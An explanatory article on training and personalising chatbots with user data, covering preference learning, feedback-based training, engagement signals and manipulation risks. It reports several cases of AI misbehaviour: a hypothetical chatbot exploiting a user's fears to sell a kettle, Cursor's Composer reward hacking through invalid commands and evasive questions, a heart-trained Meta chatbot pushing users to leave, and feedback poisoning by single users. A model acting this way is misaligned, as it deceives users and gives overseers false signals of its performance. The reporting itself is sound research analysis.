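# Personalising language models with user data: gains in quality and risks of manipulation

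## Background: how user data shapes a chatbot's answers

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that writes text piece by piece by computing how probable each possible next piece is. The company behind the chatbot sets those probabilities through training, first on a very large body of text and then on people's judgements of the model's answers. Users produce more text and judgements every day when they ask questions, correct mistakes, complain, press a thumbs-up or leave. Companies pool this material to train the next model for everybody. They also use each person's history for personalisation, which means changing a model's answers according to what is known or inferred about the individual user.

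### Two routes for one complaint

Suppose a user, Ana, asks a chatbot how to get limescale out of a kettle and receives six paragraphs on water chemistry. She replies that this is far too long and she only wants to know what to do. Her reply is implicit feedback, meaning that the company has to infer her judgement from her behaviour. A thumbs-down would have been explicit feedback, which is a rating given deliberately.

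Developers can use her complaint to train the next model. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this, built at Meta. A language model reads the complaint and rewrites the answer to address it. The rewrite and the original form a training pair, with the rewrite marked as better. Training on many such pairs changes the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its output. Ana's complaint contributes very little to this change, which affects all users, including those who would have enjoyed the water chemistry. Such feedback is common. In WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations, Jin and colleagues classified 26.5% of user messages as new attempts at an earlier request that included some feedback on the previous answer.

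The chatbot's software can also store the complaint as a note, such as "prefers short, practical answers". When Ana opens a new conversation, the software places the note in the model's context, the text that the model processes before it answers. The model's weights don't change, so if Ana deletes the note, the long answers may well come back. Companies call this feature memory. In ChatGPT's version, described in OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026), a background process reviews past chats and keeps an up-to-date summary of the user. Claude's version, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, saves individual topics as the user chats, including communication preferences.

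OpenAI gives the two routes separate settings. According to its *Data controls in ChatGPT*, training on conversations is on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts, and Ana could turn it off while keeping memory. But if training is on, OpenAI may also train on remembered information, according to its *Memory in ChatGPT*. And if Ana opts out of training but later presses thumbs-down, OpenAI may use the whole conversation around that answer. Anthropic removes the link between a chat and the user's ID before using the chat, and promises in *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* not to build profiles of people from training data.

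Pooled data usually changes a model's weights, and personal data usually goes into the context. However, Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, also describes methods that train a small set of extra weights for each user. Jin and colleagues combine the two approaches by putting a summary of each user's history into the context during training, so that one shared model becomes better at adapting to each user.

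### From a choice between two answers to a trained model

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. Training on human judgement therefore usually starts from pairs: one question, two answers, one choice. To turn choices into numbers, engineers use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the scores:

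P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten points to both scores does not change the percentage, so a score has meaning only in comparison with the score of another answer to the same question.

Nobody can observe these scores, so engineers train a second network, the reward model, to estimate them. Suppose it initially scores the short answer in Ana's pair (A) at 1.0 and the long one (B) at 2.0. The formula then gives A a 27% chance of winning, but Ana prefers A. The training error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave her choice: -ln 0.27, or about 1.31. Training reduces the loss by adjusting the reward model to raise A's score and lower B's. Once the scores have swapped, the formula gives A a 73% chance and the loss falls to 0.31. After training on many thousands of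 pairs, the reward model can score answers that no person has rated.

The next step is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. The chatbot model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more probable. This alone would push the chatbot towards whatever text scores highest, even where the reward model's estimates are worthless. So engineers subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the chatbot's probabilities move away from those of the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that the penalty keeps the chatbot close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and preserves some variety in the answers.

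The strength of the penalty, written β, strongly affects the result. Ideally, training makes the new probability of an answer proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward. Suppose that the starting model gives the short kettle answer 20% of the time and the long one 80%, and that the reward model scores the short one 1 point higher. With β at 1, the share of short answers rises to about 40%. With β at 0.5 it rises to 65%, and with β at 0.1 to more than 99.9%. Under a weak penalty, almost everyone therefore gets the short answer, although only 73% of people prefer it.

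Training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning is expensive and often unstable. Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), by running that last formula backwards. If a given set of rewards leads to one ideal chatbot, then any chatbot implies a set of rewards, and one can calculate them from how far its probabilities have moved:

implied r = β × ln(new probability / old probability) + a term that is the same for every answer to the question

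Subtracting one answer's reward from another's cancels the shared term. The remaining difference goes into the Bradley–Terry formula, so no separate reward model is needed. In Ana's example, with β at 1, the short answer's probability rises from 20% to 40.5% and the long one's falls from 80% to 59.5%. The logarithms of these ratios, new probability over old, are about 0.70 and -0.30. The gap of 1 implies a 73% preference for the short answer, the same figure the reward model gave. In training, DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with larger corrections where the current model ranks the pair wrongly. Engineers call this kind of training preference fine-tuning. Personalised versions add a description of the user to the input.

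In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters (weights), DPO matched or outperformed reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering single questions. However, a later survey, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), notes that a separate reward model with carefully tuned reinforcement learning can still perform better. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that the two methods are equivalent only under a condition that the derivation leaves implicit.

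Both methods have a more serious problem with pooled user data, which is that they give each answer one score regardless of who is reading. Jin and colleagues had a language model summarise the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from their chat histories. In these summaries, 36.0% wanted concise answers, 49.9% wanted expansive ones, and the rest showed no clear preference. If everyone with a preference compared a short answer with a long one and chose accordingly, the long answer's pooled score would settle about 0.33 higher. Even with this small lead, ideal training with β at 0.1 would turn a model that gives long answers half the time into one that gives them 96% of the time, to Ana as much as to anyone else. Gârbacea objects that such training serves an "average user" who may not exist. More data of the same kind would only estimate the average more precisely, because the people who disagree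 with it are not making a mistake. Serving them requires some information about them as individuals, which is the basic argument for personalisation.

### Prediction, persuasion and manipulation

A system that has information about Ana can use it for more than shortening the answers it gives her. People who worry about personal data usually treat three concerns as one, but each needs separate evidence.

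Prediction is estimating what someone will do, think or like. If Ana has asked for a packing list in the last week of June two years running, a system can forecast that she will ask again. The forecast may be right, but it has no effect on her holiday, so being predictable is different from being influenced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish learning, where a system fits its predictions to people, from steering, where the predictions change the people. A company can also lower its prediction error by pushing users towards the behaviour it forecast, a possibility that *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (2020) examines for online platforms. If the chatbot starts reminding Ana every June that it is time to pack, her next request is weaker evidence that the system understood her. According to *Performative Power* (2022), competition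 and outside options reduce a firm's ability to steer, and a firm with little of that ability can do no better than ordinary learning from observed data.

Persuasion means using any kind of message to change what someone believes or does. Say Ana is about to throw the kettle away. The chatbot tells her that limescale is harmless and that citric acid will dissolve it, so she keeps the kettle. She has changed her mind for a reason she can check. In the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) call this rational persuasion. The goal is in the open, and the person can weigh the evidence and reject it.

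Now suppose the chatbot's operator has secretly instructed it to sell kettles, and its memory contains a note that Ana worries about her son's health. The chatbot hints that old limescale is bad for children, and Ana buys a new kettle. This is manipulation, which is influence that bypasses a person's own judgement by deceiving them, concealing something from them or exploiting a weakness. The chatbot does all three here, but any one of them would be enough to make it manipulation.

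Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into those based on bypassing reason, on trickery and on pressure. One influential view holds that manipulation is hidden influence. That fits the kettle seller but misses guilt trips and nagging, which the target can usually see. Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition, influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness, covers those cases too, but it leaves unclear what the two kinds of influence have in common.

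Software could manipulate Ana without anyone at the company wanting it to. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) therefore considers incentives separately from intent, alongside covertness and harm. If a system's reward depends on what people do, and the system can easily influence them, training will often favour outputs that change them. Akbulut and colleagues count failed attempts as manipulation too, because they consider trying to get round someone's reasoning a harm in its own right, which they call process harm. EU law sets a narrower test.

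In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the US and UK discuss everyday problems with GPT-4o, which was pursuing a hidden aim in some conditions. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Scores from existing automated methods for detecting manipulative language did not track how far those beliefs moved. Similarly, in nine experiments with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much it changed beliefs or behaviour. A model can manipulate a lot and persuade little, or the reverse, so a count of tactics is a poor measure of influence.

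### Two claims about learning from users

The case for using all this data is that learning from users' conversations improves models and aligns them better, meaning they behave more as people want. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* credits users' content with improving accuracy, general capabilities and safety. Jin and colleagues argue that such data should help because users have a real task and notice when an answer doesn't help, whereas paid annotators judge isolated questions in an artificial setting.

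The argument against personalisation is that the same learning produces systems able to steer individuals. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) divide this process into steps: a system observes what a user does, infers something about the user, and influences the user through an adapted answer. They hypothesise, but do not show, that this loop tightens in chatbots. Any of the steps can fail. For example, a system might infer a great deal about a user and still be no better at changing her mind.

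Both claims can be true, because the same information can serve either purpose. The note about her son would help a chatbot give Ana careful advice about his medicine, but it would also help sell her a kettle. Li and colleagues argue that the risk depends on the system's objective and how it uses what it knows. The training signal is also ambiguous, because a reward model learns what people choose, and people choose flattering answers as well as correct ones. Pooled training could therefore improve most answers while also teaching a general habit of pleasing users. A model could learn this habit without knowing anything about Ana, and memory could then supply the details about her. Gârbacea, who argues for personalisation, also counts psychological manipulation among its dangers, but considers it manageable if the same safety limits apply to every user.

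## Training one model on everyone's conversations

Ordinary chats don't come with labels showing which answers were good, so a company that wants to train on them has to work this out. The best clue is usually what the user wrote next.

### What the next message reveals

Much of the public research uses WildChat, whose creators gave people free access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to keep the logs. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the user messages and found that 40% made a new request, 27% opened a conversation, 26.5% retried a request with feedback and 4.8% retried without feedback. Only 1.25% expressed praise, since satisfied users often just leave. Feedback is more common later in long conversations, making up 83% of user messages after the fifth turn.

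These shares depend heavily on what counts as feedback. Jin and colleagues give as one example of a retry a user who asked what wearing a hood signifies in a fictional world, and then how different social classes there see it. That could as easily be curiosity as a complaint. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter definition to 10,000 WildChat messages and found 17% negative, 1% positive and 82% with no clear verdict. Both counts come from language models, which can be poor at this task. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini against hand labels for 109 conversations, and the model found only 36% of the feedback. Peng and colleagues used a different model and checked 200 of its labels, and the positive and negative ones were mostly right.

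A user's silence is harder to interpret than a complaint. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a user may be happy with an answer and still not copy it, so a missing reaction doesn't prove dislike. Some answers also attract more reactions than others. For example, a programmer who runs faulty code will notice within seconds and complain, while a reader may never discover a wrong date in a history answer. A model trained only on reactions would therefore get plenty of feedback on coding errors but almost none on errors like the wrong date.

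### Rewriting the answer the user disliked

Jin and colleagues call their approach reinforcement learning from human interaction. In one version, the model being trained rewrites answers that users disliked, as with Ana's kettle. This model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. It is instructed to keep the new answer about as long as the old one unless the user wants more, and to follow safety rules even if the user objects to them. A reward model then scores both answers, and the researchers discard the pair if the rewrite scores lower. They also discard pairs where the rejected answer is very short or very bad, or where the two scores differ greatly, because unclear requests often produce such pairs. They use the remaining pairs for DPO, along with a summary of the user's preferences in up to five points.

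The other version covers requests that drew no complaint. Llama generates 64 answers to each request, a reward model scores them using the user summary, and the best and worst answers form the training pair. The user provides a real request and a history but doesn't judge any of the answers.

To avoid training on OpenAI's text, Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones written by Llama. Some of the users' complaints may therefore be about faults that the new answers don't have.

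The researchers had OpenAI's o3 model compare Llama's answers with ChatGPT's original ones on held-out WildChat conversations, judging as the user might. Llama won 32.5% of these comparisons before training and 52.0% after training on rewrites. But a control model trained on second attempts, written without access to the old answer or the complaint, won 46.3%, so 13.8 of the 19.5 points gained required no feedback. In the version with 64 answers, scoring the answers with the user summary gave a win rate of 51.3%, compared with 47.9% without it.

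The benefit of user feedback almost disappears on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard benchmark in which a model judges answers to fixed requests and scores are corrected for its preference for long answers. Training on rewrites raised Llama's win rate from 20.9% to 35.2%, but the control without complaints reached 34.7%. The 64-answer version reached 77.9% with user summaries and 77.0% without them. A shared model has to serve many people without any information about them, and in that setting the feedback added less than one percentage point.

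The study also had ten human judges each compare 50 pairs of answers. They preferred the two trained models to the original Llama in 72.6% and 74.0% of cases. This confirms that the training as a whole helped, but it doesn't show how much the complaints contributed, because the comparison was with untrained Llama.

The strongest-looking result for corrections comes from reasoning tests, but it relied on simulated users. Llama's average accuracy on four benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge rose from 26.5% to 31.8% after it was trained on rewritten solutions to maths problems. Jin and colleagues took 10,000 wrong solutions in which human annotators had already marked the faulty steps, and generated user remarks such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error." Real users who ask for help with a maths problem often can't tell which step is wrong, so the experiment is better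 evidence that accurate error reports help than that ordinary users supply them.

Most of the gain from training on rewrites depended on filtering. In a separate comparison, this training improved results on users' own requests by 23.4 points with the filters and 2.5 without them. On standard benchmarks, the gain was 17.7 points with the filters and 3.3 without. The filter is a conventional reward model trained on preference pairs, so the method still relies on the kind of feedback it is meant to replace.

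### Scoring an answer in hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without the rewrite and the reward model. Their method, self-distillation, uses the model as its own teacher. It takes the answer the user received and computes how probable the model finds each token (a word or part of a word) before and after reading the user's next message. The learning signal for token i is the logarithm of the ratio:

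A_i = log [ p(token i given the chat and the follow-up) / p(token i given the chat) ]

Both probabilities also depend on the part of the answer before token i. A is positive when the token looks better in hindsight than it did originally, and negative when it looks worse.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants a YES or NO answer. The model answers "YES, water is wet," and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities below are invented to show the arithmetic.

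| Token | Before the follow-up | After the follow-up | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.70 | 0.77 | +0.10 |
| , | 0.50 | 0.02 | −3.22 |
| water | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.69 |
| is | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| wet | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

The comma receives the largest penalty, because the answer should have ended there. "Is" and "wet" receive none, because they are likely to come next once "YES, water" has been written. Training then makes "YES" slightly more probable and the comma much less probable when the follow-up is hidden. The probabilities at each position must add up to 1, so lowering the comma's probability raises the probability of the alternatives, including ending the answer. The model is therefore more likely to give a one-word answer the next time someone demands one.

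A thumbs-down would have lowered the score of the whole answer, including the correct "YES". The method also needs no separate step to find complaints. When a user asked for an email and then asked what 27 times 4 is, the values of A for the email stayed close to zero, so the model learned almost nothing from the change of subject.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also offer a theoretical justification. If the model treats the follow-up as evidence exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes, A for the whole answer equals log [ p(follow-up given this answer) / p(follow-up in general) ]. If users also tend to send the messages that bring them the most reward, the average of this quantity equals the user's hidden reward for the answer, minus a normalising term. The researchers call these assumptions idealised, and the Bayesian one would favour the answers that users complain about. People write "I said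 YES or NO only" mostly after answers that broke the rule, so under Bayes' rule the complaint makes a long answer more probable. In practice the method avoids this problem because the prompt presents the follow-up as a future message and tells the model to use it as guidance, so the result depends on how well the model understands the complaint.

The main experiment used 14,000 conversations from *WildFeedback* (2024), a set of roughly 3% of WildChat chosen for signs of dissatisfaction, correction or revision. These conversations yielded about 50,000 answers that were followed by a user message. The table shows each model's score before and after training. IFEval tests whether answers obey explicit instructions, the hard prompts in ArenaHard-v2 cover mathematics and coding, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning.

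| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard-v2, hard prompts | ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

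Qwen3-8B improved on every benchmark. Qwen3-4B, the smallest of the four models, made both the largest single gain and the largest loss, with its score on hard prompts falling from 9.0 to 7.8. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that weaker models interpret follow-ups less reliably, which is consistent with the method's reliance on the model understanding them. Eleven of the twenty score changes were smaller than one point. OpenAI models judged AlpacaEval and ArenaHard-v2, so the largest gains reflect another model's judgement.

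When trained instead on 14,000 conversations drawn at random from WildChat, Qwen3-8B gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval rather than 2.6, and its score on hard prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4. The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the answers in the logs, which came from older OpenAI models, and its AlpacaEval win rate halved to 18.9%. The users' reactions made these conversations valuable for training, and the old answers were harmful as examples.

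A second team has since tried self-distillation on other data, with weaker results. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested it on MemoryBench, a benchmark with simulated user feedback. The average score rose from 49.2 to 49.6 for Qwen3-8B and fell from 49.8 to 48.7 for the larger Ministral3-14B.

### Lessons that should not reach everyone

Li, Pan and colleagues think the problem is that one message can contain several lessons, some of which apply more widely than others. For each point the user makes, they check whether every good answer to the original request would have to satisfy it. The correction of a false statement is required, because any good answer must get the facts right. A wish for an analogy from the kitchen fits the request but is optional. A sudden request for an unrelated poem is unusable, since it teaches the model nothing about its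 earlier answer. When Qwen3-8B applied this test to feedback from WildChat, it classed 19% of the points as required, 43% as optional and 38% as unusable.

Their system therefore trains two small sets of extra weights. The first learns the required changes through self-distillation and affects every answer. The second is used to check the finished draft and determine whether the request calls for an optional refinement. Trained on real feedback with this system, Ministral3-14B gained 2.5 points on AlpacaEval. It gained only 0.8 points when optional refinements were handled the same way as required changes.

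The same study compared feedback from simulated and real users. A language model assessed whether the feedback was relevant, specific, informative about the fault and possible to act on. In the simulated conversations, 97.0% of tasks had feedback that met all these conditions, compared with 50.4% in the real ones. Matching the two sets for type of task barely narrowed the gap. Results from simulated users, including the maths result of Jin and colleagues, therefore probably overstate the gains from the same amount of real conversation.

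Liu and colleagues provide the clearest example of users' complaints making a model worse. They had GPT-4o-mini write better answers to 20,000 requests and trained two older 7-billion-parameter models to imitate them. In some runs they gave GPT-4o-mini the user's complaint along with the request, and in others only the request. With WildChat data, including the complaints raised the score of one model, Vicuna, from 6.38 to 6.86 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions. But on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests, it lowered Vicuna's score from 28.0 to 23.4, below the 26.0 the model had scored before this training. The other model, Mistral-7B, scored 51.7 without the complaints and 31.8 with them.

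Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained on complaints learns to guess at unspoken wishes, which helps with vague requests and hurts with precise ones. Their results may also differ from those of Jin and colleagues because the training methods differed. Liu and colleagues used only the improved answers, whereas Jin and colleagues trained on filtered pairs and found that this worked better than imitation.

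Praise is a risky signal too. Liu and colleagues found that the requests before praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because users applaud a model that goes along with something it should have refused. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) retrained very small models every night on simulated users' reactions to that day's work, with the aim of keeping the data on the user's own device. In one shopping experiment, the program that classified the reactions counted users who had politely given up as satisfied, and three of five models collapsed after the first night. In a customer-service test, the program classified the reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it passed on for training were failures. The customers had thanked the agent because they couldn't see that it hadn't done the job.

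Across 97 two-week runs, models tended to end up worse when more of their lessons were failures (a rank correlation of −0.81). Even clean lessons didn't preserve the gains, because the best reader accepted so few that by day 60 its models had declined to the level of models that judged their own work. Most studies of learning from feedback test only one or a few rounds of training, so they can't detect such slow decay. Kongsilp's models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, and larger ones may hold up better.

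Some misleading feedback is deliberate. According to *LLM Hypnosis*, a single ordinary user's prompts and votes can lastingly change the answers that a model trained on user feedback gives to everyone. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that self-distillation alone cannot distinguish sincere corrections from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

### User reactions against paid annotation

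The usual alternative is to pay people to compare answers. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that large AI companies employ full-time annotators, while users could supply far more comparisons for free, but with no quality control. ChatGPT sometimes asks users to pick the better of two answers, and many presumably click without reading both. The paper proposes a statistical model that estimates how attentive each user is and filters out the careless ones.

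WildReward comes closest to a direct comparison. Peng and colleagues had a language model grade users' reactions in WildChat on a five-step scale from outright rejection to explicit satisfaction. They counted an interested follow-up question as mild approval, which is a small step towards training on engagement. After discarding the unclear middle category, they used the remaining 186,000 or so graded answers to train a reward model without preference pairs.

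The 8-billion-parameter version was competitive with eight conventional reward models, some much larger. It scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the factual answer when style and length favour the other one. The best conventional model scored 62.8%. On RewardBench it scored 86.0%, well below the leader's 95.1%. Peng and colleagues think users are good at penalising long, wrong answers, because a wrong answer gets in the way of what they are trying to do.

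They then used the reward model to train a chatbot, again Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, whereas training with ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, raised it to 60.4. The method worked only when Llama generated new answers during training. With answers collected beforehand, the average rose only to 58.6.

This is respectable evidence that reactions can replace preference pairs, but WildReward is built on Qwen3, a newer model than Llama 3, which ArmoRM uses. That difference alone could explain some of WildReward's lead. A fair comparison would train the same model twice, once on paid annotators' judgements and once on ordinary users' judgements of the same answers.

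One advantage of user reactions is that they come from more people than developers could easily pay for feedback. Peng and colleagues built training sets of equal size, and those with ten times as many users consistently produced better reward models. Jin and colleagues found the same when they compared 1,268 users with 10.

The harm from training on unchecked reactions is clearest in safety. Among the complaints in WildChat, Peng and colleagues found about 572 from users who were annoyed that the model had rightly refused a request, which is only 0.3% of the data. With these complaints corrected, the smaller reward model preferred the refusal in 90.4% of the test cases that called for one, compared with 28.5% without the correction. But on harmless requests, the correction also reduced the model's preference for the helpful answer from 97.0% to 72.0%. The company still has to decide which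 complaints to believe, and a few hundred such decisions can make the model much stricter or more lax.

### Coding assistants that learn from use

Coding tools provide the best public evidence from deployed products, because programmers reveal what they think of a suggestion by keeping or rejecting it. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, retrains its autocomplete model, Tab, on these choices. In a simplified version of the reward, described by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

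0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A model that maximises this reward will make a suggestion when the suggestion has more than a 25% chance of being accepted, and otherwise stay silent. Training it this way doesn't require anyone to label which suggestions are good.

The retrained Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore stayed almost the same (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Programmers benefited mainly from having fewer bad suggestions to dismiss.

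GitHub got a similar result for its Copilot assistant without training on customers' choices. Its model for predicting a programmer's next edit learned first from recorded editing sessions by internal volunteers, then from the scores a large reasoning model gave its suggestions. GitHub found that a small set of carefully chosen edits produced better models than a larger, less curated set. It used customers' behaviour to choose between finished versions in A/B tests, experiments that give randomly chosen users different versions of a product. The November 2025 release showed users 24.5% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 26.5% higher acceptance rate. The two companies' products and starting points differ, so these figures can't establish which approach is better. They do show that a company can make this kind of improvement without using everyone's behaviour as training data.

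Acceptance is an imperfect measure. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that focusing heavily on it can favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, which are easy to accept but save little work. The company therefore also began to optimise for how much of the suggested text stays in the code.

Cursor has gone further with Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle in which users' responses to the current model become rewards for training the next one. A new version can go out about every five hours. In an A/B test, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The gains are small, but they are more convincing than a benchmark score because they come from real users at work. The new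 version also responded 10.3% faster, which may account for some of the improvement in users' responses.

The same cycle taught Composer two ways to raise its reward without doing better work, which is called reward hacking. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail to avoid a penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, since it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the rate of edits was dropping and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder in a live product, because users who need working code will object. That protection depends on users being able to see that something has gone wrong.

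## Training on likes and continued use

The company learned from Ana's complaint what was wrong with the kettle answer and how to fix it. If she taps a heart instead, the company learns only that something in the conversation pleased her. If she keeps chatting for another ten minutes, it learns even less, since she may be enjoying herself or still waiting for a useful answer. Companies can collect these signals at almost no cost and already use them to judge whether a product is succeeding. Training on them moves a model towards whatever people like or stay for, which may not be better answers.

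### Predicting hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its Meta AI chatbot on hearts, which users can add to a message by holding a finger on it. They do this for about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. The researchers chose hearts partly because they correlate with retention. When the share of hearted answers on a new user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. These correlations are adjusted for how heavily people used the chatbot on the first day, but they don't show that earning more hearts makes users return. People who already like the chatbot may give more hearts and also be more likely to keep using it.

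The researchers then collected a million training examples and raised the share with hearts to 10%, about a hundred times the natural rate. They trained a small Llama model on these examples to estimate how likely an answer is to receive a heart, given up to ten earlier turns of the conversation. This is a reward model, like the one in Ana's example, but that one learned from one person comparing two answers to the same question. Here, answers with and without hearts come from different people in different conversations, so the model can predict hearts well by recognising grateful users or cheerful topics.

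Han and colleagues tested how much the lack of a comparison between answers matters by splitting up the pairs in a public Anthropic dataset. A reward model trained on the separated answers was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on the pairs. This is reassuring, but every answer in the dataset had a label, whereas users choose which messages to give a heart.

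Given one answer with a heart and one without, the finished model scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average score it gave each version's answers to a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. However, it was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes marked down justified refusals, which users seldom reward.

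To train the chatbot itself, the researchers used this reward alongside two conventional ones based on annotators' judgements, for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (0.3). Each reward had its own set of prompts. The chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt, and training made the highest-scoring one more likely. The researchers trained three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts, and A/B tested each on at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

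| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million answers | Helpfulness score | Violations in safety tests | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 1,097 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The gains of 9.7% and 28% therefore amount to roughly 97 and 280 extra hearts per million answers. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from about 1% to 19%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every message as independent although one user can send many.

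Han and colleagues put the loss in helpfulness at 4% and 16%. These percentages mean little because the scores have no natural zero, but the Bradley–Terry formula can roughly convert the drops in score into preference rates. A drop of 0.07 means annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 52% of the time, and a drop of 0.25 means about 56%.

In return, users mostly got a change of tone. The answers became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

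The version with the highest weight also began saying goodbye often, in phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often add a heart as they leave, so in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The reward model didn't account for the fact that the farewell and the heart both came from the conversation ending. The chatbot began to end conversations that users hadn't finished, and it answered one user's repeated gibberish with repeated farewells. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

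A chatbot that keeps saying goodbye because goodbyes earn hearts is reward hacking, but it encourages users to leave, whereas the familiar worry is that software will keep them hooked. Which bad habit a model learns depends on the signal it is trained on and on when people give that signal. Han and colleagues suggest counting a heart as a reward only when the answer also scores high on helpfulness, but they leave this to future work.

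### Engagement as the goal

Meta's stated goal for its character chatbots was engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of a model that plays characters created by users on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven preceded the public launch in July 2024. Meta ran a seven-day A/B test of each of the other eight against the model then in use.

The researchers measured engagement in two ways. Breadth is the share of periods in the test week in which a user engaged at all, averaged over users. Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at least once. The paper doesn't specify whether this amount is measured in messages, minutes or something else.

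Depth can rise even when nobody is chatting more. If ten users send 2 messages each and another ten send 20 each, depth is 11. If all the light users then leave, depth rises to 20. Breadth would fall in this case, so a rise in both is more convincing than a rise in depth alone.

Seven of the eight released versions raised both breadth and depth, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth. Pictures account for part of these gains. Letting characters draw on request raised breadth by 1.7%. The next version, which also sent unrequested pictures and included other improvements, raised it by another 2.1%.

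Although user behaviour was the target, the main reward came from paid annotators, who chatted with the characters or read logged conversations and ranked alternative answers by how engaging they were. Meta trained a reward model on these rankings. Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict users' reactions, including whether someone would send another message within ten minutes, but concluded that these models were unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning. They used two of them, one predicting whether a user would continue the chat and the other whether they would give a thumbs-up, only to help pick the best of several candidate answers as training examples.

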